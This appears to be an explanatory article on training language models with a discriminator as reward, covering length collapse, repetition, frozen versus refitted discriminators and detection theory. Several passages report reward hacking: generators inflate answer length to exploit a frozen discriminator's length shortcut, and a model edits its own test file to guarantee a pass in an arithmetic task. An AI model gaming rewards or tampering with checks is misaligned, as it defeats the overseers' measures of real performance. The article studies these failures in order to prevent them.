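# Length collapse and repetition in language models trained to match a dataset's style through a discriminator

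## How a discriminator becomes a reward for a language model

A language model can learn to write like a particular collection of texts with the help of a classifier called a discriminator. The collection's texts (the dataset texts) may come from human authors or from a stronger language model. The discriminator distinguishes them from texts written by the language model being trained, which is called the generator. Given a text, the discriminator outputs a number between 0 and 1, its estimate of the probability that the text came from the collection. Reinforcement learning, a family of methods for making rewarded behaviour more frequent, uses that number as the reward, so the generator gradually produces more texts that score highly.

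If training succeeds, the discriminator can no longer tell the model's text from the dataset's. Training can also fail even as the score rises, with outputs that shrink to a few words, run on far too long, or repeat themselves.

Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues (2014) introduced the pairing of generator and discriminator in *Generative Adversarial Nets* and tested it on images. Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2016) applied it to text in *SeqGAN* by turning the discriminator's output into a reward, and Ho and Ermon (2016) did the same in *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning* to imitate expert behaviour in simulated control tasks. Wu, Li and Yu (2021) note in *TextGAIL* that many text versions did worse than ordinary next-token training when researchers compared the two across a range of sampling temperatures, which control how random the choice of words is.

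Using a discriminator as a reward came back in 2025 and 2026, largely because style is hard to state as a rule but can be shown in examples. *Right in the Right Way* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2026) points out that no program can check a story's stylistic coherence against a reference answer, yet human writing shows such qualities consistently across many texts. *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans* (Wiliński, Liu and Nagpal, 2026) adds that ordinary fine-tuning on examples produces no explicit objective that anyone could inspect or optimise further.

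### Why the verdict has to become a reward

A language model writes one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time. At each step, it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, given the prompt and the text so far. The software draws one token from that distribution, appends it to the text, and repeats the process. The text ends only when the software draws the end-of-text token, which is part of the vocabulary, or reaches any length cap the operator has set. Small changes in the end-of-text token's probability can therefore greatly affect length. If that probability were 1% at every step, texts would average 100 tokens, and if it were 2%, they would average 50.

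The usual way to teach a model from examples is supervised fine-tuning (SFT). The model receives a text from the dataset up to some point, and training raises the probability of the next token in that text, which may be the end-of-text token. This probability is a smooth function of the model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, so calculus can give its gradient, which shows the direction to change each parameter to raise the probability.

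A discriminator's score for a sampled text has no such path back to the parameters. With images, the gradient can indicate that a pixel should be slightly brighter, and the generator can make that change. Yu and colleagues object that for text, the vocabulary probably has no token corresponding to a slight change in a word. Sampling is another obstacle. A tiny change to the parameters shifts the probabilities a little, but with the same random numbers it almost always yields the same text and therefore the same score. Occasionally a different token is drawn and the score jumps. The slope is therefore zero nearly everywhere, so it can't guide learning. The score is instead used as a reward, most simply as a sequence-level reward, which is one number for the finished text and carries no information about which words earned it.

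### One round of training

A round begins with a batch of prompts, for each of which the generator writes one or more texts. Chi, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models*, who trained small open models on answers from GPT-5-Chat, drew eight per prompt. The discriminator scores every text, and the generator then gets an update by policy gradient ("policy" is the reinforcement-learning word for the generator):

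∇J = E[ R(y) · ∇ log π(y) ], averaged over texts y drawn from the generator π

Here J is the average reward, R(y) is the reward for text y, and π(y) is the probability that the generator writes y. For each sampled text, training finds the parameter change that would make that text more likely and takes a step in that direction in proportion to the reward. The reward is only a multiplier, so there is no need to differentiate the discriminator.

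The probability of a text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so log π(y) is a sum over tokens. With one reward for the whole text, the same multiplier applies to each of them. A good sentence, a stock phrase in the middle and the end-of-text token all go up together if the text scored well. (Yu and colleagues estimated a separate value for each token, by completing partial texts several times and averaging the scores.)

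In practice, the multiplier usually depends on how a text's score compares with the scores of the other texts. Chi and colleagues subtract the mean score of the eight texts from each score and divide the result by the standard deviation of the scores. Training then makes a text with a score of 0.6 more likely if the other seven average 0.4, and less likely if they average 0.8.

Now the discriminator needs retraining, since the generator no longer writes as it did. Its training data are dataset texts and fresh generator texts, commonly in equal numbers, and its loss, the quantity that training makes small, is

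L(D) = − E[ log D(y) ] over dataset texts − E[ log(1 − D(y)) ] over generator texts

A low score on a dataset text raises the left-hand term, and a high score on a generator text raises the right-hand one. Goodfellow and colleagues worked out the discriminator that minimises this loss. Write ρ(y) for the probability of text y in the dataset distribution. That text contributes −ρ(y) log D(y) − π(y) log(1 − D(y)) to the loss, and setting the slope with respect to D(y) to zero gives

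D*(y) = ρ(y) / (ρ(y) + π(y))

A text three times as probable under the dataset distribution as under the generator gets a score of 0.75. If the two distributions match, every text gets 0.5. Goodfellow and colleagues proved that this match is the only optimum of the game between the generator and the discriminator, provided both have unlimited capacity.

D* is a ratio of frequencies, not a measure of quality, and it depends on what the generator was writing when the discriminator was last trained. Suppose that 10% of the dataset's stories open with dialogue and 40% of the generator's do, and that the discriminator sees only this feature. The ideal scores are 0.2 for dialogue openings and 0.6 for all others, so the updates make dialogue openings rarer. If their share falls to 2%, the ideal scores become 0.83 for dialogue and 0.48 for the rest, and the updates should then make dialogue openings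 more common. This correction requires retraining the discriminator. A frozen one would keep giving scores of 0.2 and 0.6 until dialogue openings disappeared. Goodfellow and colleagues warned that a generator collapses onto too few outputs if it trains too long without an update to the discriminator.

Real discriminators are neural networks or simpler classifiers trained on finite data, so they only approximate D*. Early in training, the discriminator can also be much stronger than the generator. Every generated text then scores close to zero and the generator has almost nothing to learn from, as Lu, Zhu and colleagues (2018) describe in their survey *Neural Text Generation*. For this reason, most recipes start with SFT, which brings the generator close to the dataset before adversarial training begins. In one of Chi and colleagues' runs, skipping this warm-up for the generator lowered a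 GPT-4o judge's average rating from 50.8 to 49.7.

The form of the reward also matters. Damani and colleagues use D as the reward, whereas Wiliński and colleagues use log D. If two poor texts score 0.01 and 0.001, their rewards differ by only 0.009 under D but by 2.3 under log D. Chi and colleagues mostly use a pairwise loss, which trains the discriminator only to score a dataset text above the generator's text for the same prompt, and they use the raw, unbounded score as the reward. The ideal score under that loss is log(ρ/π) plus a constant, so this reward also depends on the ratio ρ/π.

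### Divergence, penalty and entropy

Two quantities keep turning up in attempts to stabilise this loop. One is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution lies from another:

KL(π ‖ q) = Σ π(y) · log( π(y) / q(y) )

Suppose a text can only stop or continue at a given point. A model q gives each option a 50% probability, while the generator π stops with 90% probability. With natural logarithms, KL(π ‖ q) = 0.9 · log(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 · log(0.1/0.5) ≈ 0.37. Swapping the distributions gives a different value, KL(q ‖ π) ≈ 0.51. The divergence is zero when the distributions are identical.

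With a KL penalty, training maximises the average reward minus β times the generator's divergence from a fixed reference model, often a copy of the generator from before the reinforcement learning. Suppose that stopping in the example gets a reward of 1 and going on gets 0. Moving from 50% to 90% stopping raises the average reward from 0.5 to 0.9. At β = 0.1 the penalty is 0.04, so the generator still gains by moving. At β = 2 the penalty is 0.74, which leaves only 0.16, so the generator does better to stay at 50%. Chi and colleagues set β to 0.001, as do Damani and colleagues in their story-writing runs.

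Entropy measures how spread out a single distribution is: H(π) = −Σ π(y) · log π(y). An even choice between stopping and going on has an entropy of 0.69, while a 90/10 choice has an entropy of 0.33. An entropy bonus adds a multiple of the entropy to the reward, which discourages the generator from settling on one option. Ho and Ermon included this term in their objective but gave it a positive weight on only one of their nine control tasks.

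A KL penalty and an entropy bonus push the generator in the same direction when the reference model gives stopping and continuing equal probability, but their effects differ when it favours one of them. If the reference model stops 90% of the time, the KL penalty keeps the generator near 90%, while the entropy bonus pulls it towards 50%.

### What changes compared with supervised fine-tuning

SFT and discriminator training can use the same dataset, but they expose the model to different text. During SFT, the model always continues a passage from the dataset. When it later generates text, it continues its own output, and an early mistake can put it in a situation that training never covered. This mismatch is called exposure bias. Discriminator training scores complete texts that the model wrote itself, including any mistakes.

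SFT and discriminator training also penalise omissions differently. SFT minimises KL(ρ ‖ π), up to a constant, which becomes very large if the generator almost never produces something in the dataset. With an ideal, constantly refitted discriminator and log(ρ/π) as the reward, the policy gradient instead reduces KL(π ‖ ρ), which penalises omissions much less. For example, if the dataset is split evenly between two kinds of story, a generator that writes one kind 99% of the time has a KL(ρ ‖ π) of 1.61 and a KL(π ‖ ρ) of 0.64. If it never writes the other kind, KL(ρ ‖ π) becomes infinite, while KL(π ‖ ρ) rises only to 0.69. Both are zero only at a perfect match, so the difference matters when the generator cannot match the dataset or has not yet done so.

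In a toy experiment by Chi and colleagues, the teacher's distribution over ten categories had several peaks, but the student could form only one. SFT spread the student's probability across all the categories, while discriminator training concentrated it on a region the student could reach.

In their experiments with real language models, SFT reproduced more of the teacher's short word sequences than discriminator training did but got lower ratings from GPT-4o, which they take as a sign that the discriminator conveys overall style better. That may be right, but GPT-4o may also have favored longer answers. For their largest student, answers averaged 319 tokens after SFT, close to the teacher's 329, and 439 after discriminator training. They had also chosen the checkpoint that averaged 439 tokens partly because its answers were an acceptable length.

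### How the training fails

Reward hacking means raising the score in a way that does not serve the score's purpose. Damani and colleagues measured it directly in an arithmetic task where the model could edit its own test file, by subtracting the reward under the unedited test from the reward under the edited one. Style has no equivalent of the unedited test, so researchers can only track properties that a reader would notice but the score may not reflect. Length and repetition are the easiest of these to count.

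Length collapse is a drift during training towards texts much shorter than the dataset's. Lu and colleagues reported that SeqGAN "always tends to generate short sequences", and their explanation was that short texts are easier to learn well and so score higher. (Yu and colleagues' own experiments used sequences of a fixed length, so their generator had no decision to make about stopping.)

Training against a discriminator evidently does not always push length in the same direction. When Chi and colleagues froze the discriminator, answers grew longer, reaching as many as 1,300 tokens after about 300 training steps. When Damani and colleagues showed their discriminator whole stories, length swung widely rather than steadily growing or shrinking.

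Repetition within a text means that phrases recur in a single output. Wu and colleagues measure it as the share of duplicate word sequences in a text. Damani and colleagues found stories stuck in redundant loops after SFT alone, which shows that repetition can occur without a discriminator. Any count of repetition should therefore be reported with the starting model's count.

Repetition across texts means that different outputs resemble one another. A common measure, Self-BLEU, compares each text with the rest of the batch. The extreme case is mode collapse, where the generator covers only a small part of the variety in the dataset. Lu and colleagues attribute this to the policy gradient, which keeps raising the probability of tokens that have already scored well. Repetition across texts can occur without repetition within them, as when a generator answers every prompt with the same varied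 paragraph. A generator may also write many different stories that each repeat their own phrases over and over.

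## Why the discriminator's score depends on the length of the text

A text's length affects an ideal discriminator's score in two ways. A longer text contains more evidence about its origin, which gives short outputs an advantage. Length is also evidence itself when a given length is more common in the generator's outputs than in the dataset, or less common. This second effect favours whichever outputs, short or long, the generator produces too rarely.

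### Short texts contain less evidence

The ideal score ρ(y) / (ρ(y) + π(y)) depends only on the log-ratio r(y) = log( ρ(y) / π(y) ):

D*(y) = σ(r(y)), where σ(r) = 1 / (1 + e^(−r))

The function σ, called the sigmoid, turns a log-ratio of 0 into a score of 0.5 and a large negative one into a score near 0. Like log π(y), the log-ratio is a sum with one term per token:

r(y) = Σ log( ρ(token | text so far) / π(token | text so far) )

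These terms are negative on average in text that the generator wrote, because the generator π tends to pick tokens that it gives more probability than the dataset distribution ρ does. At each step, the average term is −KL(π ‖ ρ) for the next token. The sum includes more of these terms for a long text than for a short one.

Suppose the average term is −0.02 nats (the unit of natural logarithms). The generator then typically gives its own tokens about 2% more probability than the dataset distribution would, a difference no reader could notice in a single word. The average log-ratio is −0.5 for a 25-token text and −4 for a 200-token text, which correspond to scores of about 0.38 and 0.02. Individual texts scatter around these averages, so the mean scores are closer together, at about 0.40 and 0.12 if the log-ratios follow a normal distribution.

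To match the short text's score at 200 tokens by writing better, the generator would have to shrink the gap per token from 0.02 to 0.0025 nats. Stopping early only requires raising the probability of one token. When a batch contains texts of both lengths, the short ones tend to score above the batch mean, so the updates make early stopping more likely. Dividing by the standard deviation of the scores, as Chi and colleagues do, keeps this effect just as strong even if every score is close to zero.

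### How detectability grows with length

Research on detecting machine-written text supports the premise that longer texts are easier to classify. *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection* (Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues, 2023) shows that the best possible detector labels a text as machine-written when π(y) is at least as large as ρ(y), which is the same rule as the ideal discriminator with a cut-off at 0.5. The number of samples this detector needs grows with 1/δ², where δ is the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to any set of texts. With δ = 0.1, a single sample allows an AUROC of at most 0.6, where AUROC is the chance that the detector ranks a random machine text as more machine-like than a random human one, and 0.5 is guessing. With more samples, this limit approaches 1 exponentially fast. The proof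 for this case assumes that samples are independent, but successive tokens in a text depend on each other.

Ippolito, Duckworth and colleagues (2019) measured this effect in *Automatic Detection of Generated Text is Easiest when Humans are Fooled*. They cut human texts and texts from GPT-2, a purely pretrained model, to ten lengths between 2 and 192 tokens, and trained a separate classifier for each length so that length itself gave no clue. As the texts got longer, accuracy rose from 55% to about 81% when GPT-2 sampled from its full or nearly full distribution. Under the same normal approximation as before, 81% at 192 tokens corresponds to a usable gap of about 0.008 nats per token. The illustrative gap of 0.02 would allow 92% accuracy at 200 tokens, so it describes a generator that is rather easy to detect.

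Detectors also catch more text from current instruction-tuned models when the text is longer. In *How Short Is Too Short?*, Janga and Zhan (2026) tested detectors on texts from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Mistral-7B-Instruct, with a separate cut-off for each length intended to flag 5% of human texts. Binoculars, a detector that compares the predictions of two language models, caught 10.5% of machine texts at 10 tokens and 59.1% at 200. A simpler detector, based on how probable GPT-2 finds the text, caught 3.7% at 10 tokens, no better than chance, and 36.3% at 200. Janga and Zhan also derive a formula in which the length needed for reliable detection grows with the inverse square of the separation per token, so halving the separation quadruples the length.

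Evidence accumulates less evenly than the constant 0.02 suggests. When Ippolito and colleagues restricted GPT-2 to its 40 most likely tokens at each step, a detector needed only two tokens to reach about 90% accuracy. Most of the evidence was in the first token, and accuracy fell to about 65% when GPT-2 was given one human-written token to start from. *Smaller Language Models are Better Black-box Machine-Generated Text Detectors* (2023) reports diminishing returns after about 75 to 100 tokens. Some passages may also provide no evidence. *Hidden Human-Like Nature of Machine-Generated Texts* (2026) proves that detection takes more sentences when parts of a machine text are indistinguishable from human writing. Under a bound in *Advancing Machine-Generated Text Detection from an Easy to Hard Supervision Perspective* (2025), a machine text that is half human-like must be four times as long for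 the same guarantee.

These experiments support the claim that the origin of a short text is harder to detect, but none of them trained a generator against the detector, so they can't show how far a generator would exploit this.

### The frequency of each length pushes back

The end-of-text token contributes a term to the log-ratio like any other token. The same sum can therefore be rearranged into a part for the length L and a part for the wording at that length:

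r(y) = log( ρ(L) / π(L) ) + log( ρ(y | L) / π(y | L) )

Here ρ(L) is the share of dataset texts with length L, and π(L) is the generator's share. Suppose that the gap of 0.02 nats per token now measures only the difference in wording, and that the generator starts with the same length shares as the dataset. The length part is then zero, and a 25-token text has an advantage of 0.02 × 175 = 3.5 in the log-ratio over a 200-token text. As the updates raise π(25), a refitted discriminator scores 25-token texts lower. If the 200-token score stays fixed, the advantage disappears once the generator's share of 25-token texts is about 33 times the dataset's, since e^3.5 ≈ 33.

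In practice, long texts become rarer as short ones become more common, which raises the long texts' score, so only the relative factor of 33 matters. Suppose half of the dataset's texts have 25 tokens and half have 200. The two lengths then score equally when 97% of the generator's texts are short, which makes short texts 1.9 times as common as in the dataset and long texts 17 times rarer.

So even an ideal, constantly refitted discriminator can allow a severe drift toward short texts before stopping it. As the generator learns to word its texts more like the dataset, its text lengths also move back toward the dataset's. If the gap in wording falls to 0.002 nats per token, the factor of 33 shrinks to 1.4, and the share of short texts settles at 59% instead of 97%.

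This correction requires a discriminator that detects the change in length, and several common design choices hinder that. The simplest example is slow refitting, because 25-token texts keep scoring about 0.38 until the next refit, however common they become.

The discriminator's input may also not show how long the full text is. If the discriminator trains on excerpts of many lengths from both sources, short inputs are not unusual, and a generator that stops early is not penalized for it unless a mark separates finished texts from excerpts. Chen, Li and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Sub-sequence for Text Generation*, trained their discriminators partly on such excerpts. They cut texts at the dataset's average length and scored the openings along with the whole texts. Damani and colleagues pass extracted features to their discriminator instead of the raw text. If such features carry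 no information about length, refitting the discriminator cannot restore the penalty.

Averaging the score over tokens removes most of the advantage of short texts, since the average term in the illustration is −0.02 at any length, but it also removes the means of penalising them. Short texts keep a small advantage because an average over few tokens varies more. In a simulation by Janga and Zhan, a single cut-off chosen for 200-token texts detected 52.5% of machine texts at 10 tokens and about 60% at 200. Finally, a discriminator that receives the full text may still be too weak, or too briefly trained, to detect that the share of texts at each length has changed.

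### The early reports of short outputs

Several papers from 2018 mention short outputs but offer very little measurement of them. Lu and colleagues note in one sentence of their survey that SeqGAN tends to generate short sequences, which they class as a special case of mode collapse. Their benchmark compares six adversarial systems and ordinary next-token training on image captions and news sentences. It reports word-sequence overlap and likelihood, but not output length.

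Their explanation, that short sequences are easier to learn well, differs from the derivation above because it implies a smaller gap per token in short texts, whereas the log-ratio favours short texts even if the gap per token is the same at every length. Both could be true. Chen and colleagues similarly argue that shorter sequences contain fewer modes, or distinct kinds of text to cover, and they compile figures from an artificial task. In this task, a randomly initialised model produces the "dataset", and generated sequences are scored by their negative log-likelihood under that model. At a fixed length of 20, SeqGAN's sequences scored 8.74 and the source model's own scored 5.75. At a length of 40, the scores were 10.31 and 4.07, so the difference roughly doubled, from 3.0 to 6.2. Longer sequences therefore seem harder to learn in this task. But the difference grew almost as much with next-token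 training, from 3.3 to 6.3, and because the lengths were fixed, the figures don't show whether SeqGAN tends to produce short outputs.

In *Diversity-Promoting GAN*, Xu, Ren and colleagues (2018) adapted SeqGAN to continue a given text and compared its word counts with those from next-token training on three datasets. SeqGAN wrote 7% fewer words on Yelp reviews, 23% more on Amazon reviews and 3% more in film dialogue. It therefore didn't consistently shorten the text, although this adapted version differs slightly from the system that Lu and colleagues described. Xu and colleagues also note that a simple classifier reached almost 99% accuracy on these tasks, which left most generated texts with rewards around zero. The reward may therefore have had only a weak effect on length in either direction.

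The observation by Yang, Hu and colleagues (2018), in *Unsupervised Text Style Transfer using Language Models as Discriminators*, has a different cause. They rewrote sentences in another style, such as turning negative reviews into positive ones. Their discriminator was a language model of the target style, and the generator's loss was the negative log-probability of its sentence under that model. In the notation used here, the reward is log ρ(y) instead of log( ρ(y) / π(y) ). Every token therefore adds to the loss, even in a sentence from the dataset.

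The size of this effect follows from the perplexity they report for their original review sentences, 35.8 for negative and 38.8 for positive. Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss per token, so each token adds about 3.6 nats, some 180 times the gap in the illustration. Dropping ten tokens lowers the total loss by about 36 nats. Stopping in an odd place adds loss too, but even if the language model gives the stop a probability of only 1%, it adds 4.6 nats, less than two more tokens would. In most of their experiments, they also didn't refit the language model to correct the drift. They found that training it against generated sentences made the process unstable, so after the first task they trained it on real sentences only and then kept it fixed.

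Yang and colleagues say they noticed the preference for short sentences in "preliminary experimentation". They then divided the loss by sentence length and, at the same time, forced each output to be exactly as long as its input. They say this stabilised training and prevented overly short outputs, but they report no output lengths from before or after the changes and no separate test of either one. Forcing the length would have prevented the collapse by itself, because the generator could no longer stop early, so it is unknown whether dividing by length would have been enough.

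### When the length difference favours long texts

The length part of the log-ratio is positive for any length that the generator produces less often than it occurs in the dataset. It therefore raises the score of long texts if the dataset's texts are longer than the generator's first outputs. Suppose that 99% of the dataset's texts have 200 tokens and 1% have 25, while the generator starts with an even split. The length part is then higher for long texts by log 99 ≈ 4.6. This outweighs the 3.5 by which the wording part is higher for short texts, so the updates make outputs longer. If only 90% of the dataset's texts were long, the difference in the length part would be log 9 ≈ 2.2, which is less than 3.5, and outputs would get shorter.

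In the first of these examples, constantly refitting the discriminator would end the growth when about 25% of the outputs were still short. A frozen discriminator would keep rewarding length, possibly far beyond anything in the dataset. It has learned from texts of 25 and 200 tokens that longer ones usually come from the dataset, but it hasn't been trained on texts of 1,000 tokens. A classifier that adds a positive weight times the length to its score will score a text of that length even higher. Length is then a shortcut feature, a surface property that raises the score without any improvement in style.

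Wiliński and colleagues could read such weights directly, because their discriminator is a logistic model over eight named features, including length. They trained it separately on answers for adults and for children, and the weights on length and squared length were positive for both audiences. Ignoring the terms that multiply length by other features, these weights roughly triple the odds that an answer came from the dataset when its length grows from 500 to 1,000 tokens. With this discriminator frozen, the generator's answers grew much longer, although early in the run they already averaged 574 tokens, compared with 532 in the dataset. A weight in such a model describes the effect of length with the other features, including a rating of helpfulness, held constant, so it can be positive even when the generator already writes more than the dataset. Average lengths before training therefore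 do not reliably predict whether the generator's answers will grow or shrink.

A discriminator that uses length as a shortcut can also favour short texts. The survey *Detecting AI-Generated Text* (2024) describes detectors trained on data in which ChatGPT's answers were longer than human answers to the same prompts. When length was not controlled for, these detectors tended to mistake longer human texts for machine text. Such a detector, used as a reward, would favour shorter texts regardless of their style.

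Matching the lengths of the training texts helps only in part, because length and style can be related. *Grounding Language Models in Speech Does Not Fix "AI Flavor"* (2026) gives an example from direct preference optimisation, which trains a model on pairs of preferred and rejected texts without a discriminator. The aim was a more colloquial style, and a language model judged the pairs. It chose the shorter text in 68% of the pairs with an agreed verdict, and the outputs of one trained version collapsed to a median of 75 characters. When the texts in each pair were matched to within 30 characters, the outputs were still only 170 characters long, compared with 213 for the version that finally met the length target, because colloquial writing tends to be brief. A discriminator trained on chatty dataset texts could have the same problem, since some of the difference in length would be part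 of the style that the generator is supposed to learn.

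## What happens when the discriminator is frozen, refitted or shown less of the text

Wiliński et al. and Chi et al. each trained generators against both a frozen and a refitted discriminator. In both experiments, freezing the discriminator led to answers far longer than the dataset's, and refitting it prevented most of that growth.

### Freezing and refitting with the same eight features

Wiliński and colleagues ran the better-controlled comparison, using a method they call PARED. Their dataset contains 4,000 answers by GPT-5.1, half for adults and half for children. The generator is Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct after supervised fine-tuning on those answers. The discriminator uses eight features of each answer: helpfulness and harmlessness ratings from a larger language model, the shares of five topics, and the length in tokens. It computes its score from these numbers, their squares and their pairwise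 products.

Both runs begin by fitting the discriminator to dataset answers and the generator's initial answers. It then stays fixed in one run and is refitted for every new batch in the other. Half of the weight in each refit goes to the initial data. The other half goes to the generator's answers from the last 30 steps, with older ones counting less, and to the matching dataset answers. Both runs use the same KL penalty and train for 1,250 steps.

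With the frozen discriminator, the mean length rose from 574 tokens in the first 50 steps to 1,480 in the last 50. With refitting, it rose from 553 to 648. The dataset's mean is 532. The growth with the frozen discriminator is consistent with that discriminator's positive weights on length.

The discriminator's AUC (called AUROC in the detection studies) is the chance that a random dataset answer scores higher than a random generated one. In the frozen run it fell to 0.076, averaged over the two audiences, so the generator's answers outscored the dataset's in about 92% of pairs. In the refitted run it ended at 0.54, close to the 0.5 that a perfect imitation would give. An ideal discriminator fitted to the generator's current texts cannot have an AUC below 0.5, because texts with a high ratio ρ/π are by definition more common in the dataset. An AUC far below 0.5 therefore means that the discriminator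 is out of date and that the generator's texts have more of the rewarded features than the dataset's. Checking for this warning sign takes little compute, and it works even if nobody knows which feature the generator is exploiting.

The longer answers were also worse. Gemini 2.5 Flash compared each trained model's answers with those of the original Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct. Leaving out ties, the trained model won 79.0% of comparisons after SFT alone, 58.1% after further training against the frozen discriminator, and 85.8% after training against the refitted one. In a direct comparison, the refitted run's answers beat the frozen run's 84.2% of the time. The common bias of language-model judges towards long answers can't explain this result, since the longer answers lost.

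The failure did not occur when Wiliński and colleagues started from the instruction-tuned model without SFT. The table gives the results of all four runs. The length gap is the average number of tokens by which the generator's lengths would have to change to match the dataset's. It is converted from the normalised distances they report and averaged over the two audiences.

| Starting model | Discriminator | Length gap (tokens) | AUC | Win-rate |
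|---|---|---|---|---|
| After SFT | Frozen | 968 | 0.08 | 58.1% |
| After SFT | Refitted | 154 | 0.54 | 85.8% |
| Instruction-tuned only | Frozen | 73 | 0.61 | 67.0% |
| Instruction-tuned only | Refitted | 71 | 0.68 | 72.1% |

When training started from the instruction-tuned model, refitting the discriminator made no real difference to length. Answers from the run with the refitted discriminator won 53.4% of direct comparisons with those from the frozen run, which is too close to half to settle which was better.

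The initial discriminator may explain why the two starting points behaved so differently. After SFT, the generator's answers were so close to the dataset's that the AUC began at 0.52, barely better than chance. The discriminator's weights reflected very small differences, and the generator could raise its score mainly by exaggerating them. For the instruction-tuned model, the AUC began at 0.83, so there were large, real differences for training to reduce. This explanation is a guess that the experiments did not test. The confidence intervals account only for the choice of test prompts, so another training run with the same settings might give different results.

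### The same failure with a language model as the discriminator

Chi and colleagues, who call their method GAD, found the same failure with a far more flexible discriminator. Their discriminator is a copy of the generator with an added output that gives the prompt and full answer a single score. It learns its own features instead of using hand-picked ones, so it has no separate weight for length that researchers could inspect.

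In the frozen run, the generator was first fine-tuned on GPT-5-Chat's answers for one epoch (one pass through the training data). The discriminator then trained for two epochs on answers from the generator, which was held fixed. Finally, the generator trained against the frozen discriminator. After about 300 steps, answers of up to 1,300 tokens appeared, about four times as long as GPT-5-Chat's average answer and close to the 1,536-token limit.

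When the language model and the discriminator trained together, Chi and colleagues saw no sign of reward hacking over what they describe as thousands of steps. The run had about 2,400 steps, but the first third was warm-up, so the adversarial part lasted about 1,600, still more than five times as long as the frozen discriminator took to fail.

The runs differed in more than refitting. The frozen discriminator had trained for two epochs on answers from a fixed generator, while the refitted one had trained for only one epoch, alongside a generator that was also learning, before adversarial training began. Chi and colleagues also selected their final models partly for acceptable length, without defining the acceptable range, so the lengths they report don't show how far other versions drifted.

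Any style scorer fixed before training has the same weakness, even if it was never a discriminator. For instance, a model trained to judge whether two passages have the same author could serve as a reward for imitating a particular author. It would have learned from finished human prose, so its scores for texts that stop too early or ramble on would be untested.

### Keeping the discriminator informative

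A refitted discriminator also has to remain useful for training the generator. Chi and colleagues tested this by changing one part of their method at a time and comparing GPT-4o's ratings. With a 7-billion-parameter generator, SFT alone scored 49.2 on their main test set and an average of 48.3 on three others. The full method scored 50.8 and 50.0. When they skipped the discriminator's warm-up, so that a fine-tuned generator was paired with an untrained discriminator, the ratings fell to 49.0 and 47.7, lower than with no adversarial training. Skipping the generator's warm-up lowered the ratings less.

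A larger discriminator did not help. With a 3-billion-parameter generator, replacing the 3-billion discriminator with a 7-billion one lowered the ratings from 48.9 and 47.9 to 47.8 and 46.9. With a 7-billion generator, a 14-billion discriminator made almost no difference. A large discriminator may distinguish generated text from the dataset's text too easily, but Chi and colleagues conclude only that the generator and discriminator should be balanced.

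The discriminator's loss mattered about as much as its size. With the 3-billion-parameter generator, the pairwise loss gave ratings of 48.9 and 47.9. The standard loss, which classifies each text separately, gave 47.9 and 46.4, barely above the 47.5 and 46.2 from SFT alone. The results include ratings but not lengths, so they don't show whether any of these choices limited length growth.

### Leaving length out of the discriminator's input

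If length is the shortcut, the simplest remedy is to remove it from the discriminator's input. Wiliński and colleagues repeated their four runs with only the other seven features. Starting from the SFT model, the win-rate was 83.7% with the frozen discriminator and 84.6% with the refitted one. Starting from the instruction-tuned model, it was 83.2% and 84.6%. So without length as a feature, freezing the discriminator barely lowered the win-rate compared with refitting it. They report only win-rates for these runs, so the length of the answers is unknown.

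Removing other features can make the discriminator rely more on length. As a diagnostic, Wiliński and colleagues fitted a discriminator to length and the five topics, without the two ratings. Its score on new texts mostly measured length, with a correlation of 0.94 for adults and 0.92 for children.

A short list of features also limits what refitting can correct. The discriminator in these experiments cannot distinguish generated text from the dataset's text once the averages of its features, their squares and their products match. None of the eight features counts repeated phrases, so a generator could repeat itself without losing reward, as long as the repetition did not affect its ratings or topics.

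Damani and colleagues instead gave their discriminator a written summary of each story. Their method, VARL, pays the discriminator's score only for outputs that pass a separate test:

R(y) = pass(y) · D(φ(y))

Here pass(y) is 1 or 0, and φ(y) is the part or description of the output that the discriminator receives. In story writing, a language model judge compares the generated story with the human story for the same prompt, and the generated story passes if the judge prefers it. A story that fails gets no reward, however human it seems.

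The test, or gate, also affects which form of reward works. Wiliński and colleagues could use log D because every answer received it. If only passing stories received log D and failing stories received 0, a passing story with D = 0.2 would receive log 0.2 ≈ −1.6, less than a failing one, and the updates would make passing stories rarer. With D itself as the reward, a passing story always receives more than a failing one.

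In the story-writing experiment, Damani and colleagues started from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct after SFT and used 25,000 popular stories from a Reddit writing forum. The share of generated stories that a second judge, GPT-5.5, preferred to the human ones rose from 2% to 22%. Training on the first judge's verdict alone raised this share slightly further but narrowed the mix of styles. More than half of the stories it produced had an ominous tone, compared with 10% of the human stories. Training on the discriminator alone kept the mix of styles close to the human one but barely increased the share that the second judge preferred.

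When Damani and colleagues showed the discriminator whole stories, it relied heavily on length, which caused wide swings in story length. When they showed it summaries instead, training was steadier and more stories passed the judge. They show this in training curves but don't give lengths in the text.

If the discriminator is refitted too slowly, the length of generated stories can oscillate. Suppose that human stories average 600 tokens and generated ones 500. The discriminator scores longer stories higher, and the generator may reach 700 tokens before refitting reverses this. The updates then favour shorter stories, perhaps until the average is back at 500. This cycle can continue for as long as the generator's length changes faster than the discriminator adjusts to it.

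Damani and colleagues took two precautions against cycles. They trained the discriminator on equal shares of recent outputs and earlier ones stored in a replay buffer. If the generated texts in a batch include both 500-token and 700-token stories, for example, neither "longer" nor "shorter" is a reliable sign of a human story. They also updated the discriminator only when its accuracy on the latest batch was below 80%, to keep it from becoming too strong. Length still swung when the discriminator received whole stories.

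The summaries still reveal some information about length. They contain up to three sentences each on plot, characters, coherence, style and engagement, and the instructions for the style part include judging whether the story is concise or repetitive. The discriminator receives no token count, but it can still penalise a story that the summary describes as rambling.

It is less clear whether summaries would be enough without the judge, which was used in both versions of the experiment and was instructed not to prefer a story merely for being shorter. A judge that rejects incoherent or unfinished stories could itself limit how far length drifts. The comparison therefore shows that summaries helped when combined with a judge, which is an easier case than training on the discriminator's score alone.

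The gate also gives no protection if the generator can get around it. In the arithmetic task of Damani and colleagues, editing the test file guarantees a pass. If the reward were pass + D, an edited test would earn about 1 even when the discriminator scored it near 0. With the product, pass × D, it earns about 0. The additive reward did much worse than the product on this task, but the two performed about equally well on a bug-fixing task, where small, human-looking edits could pass the tests.

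### Judging two answers side by side

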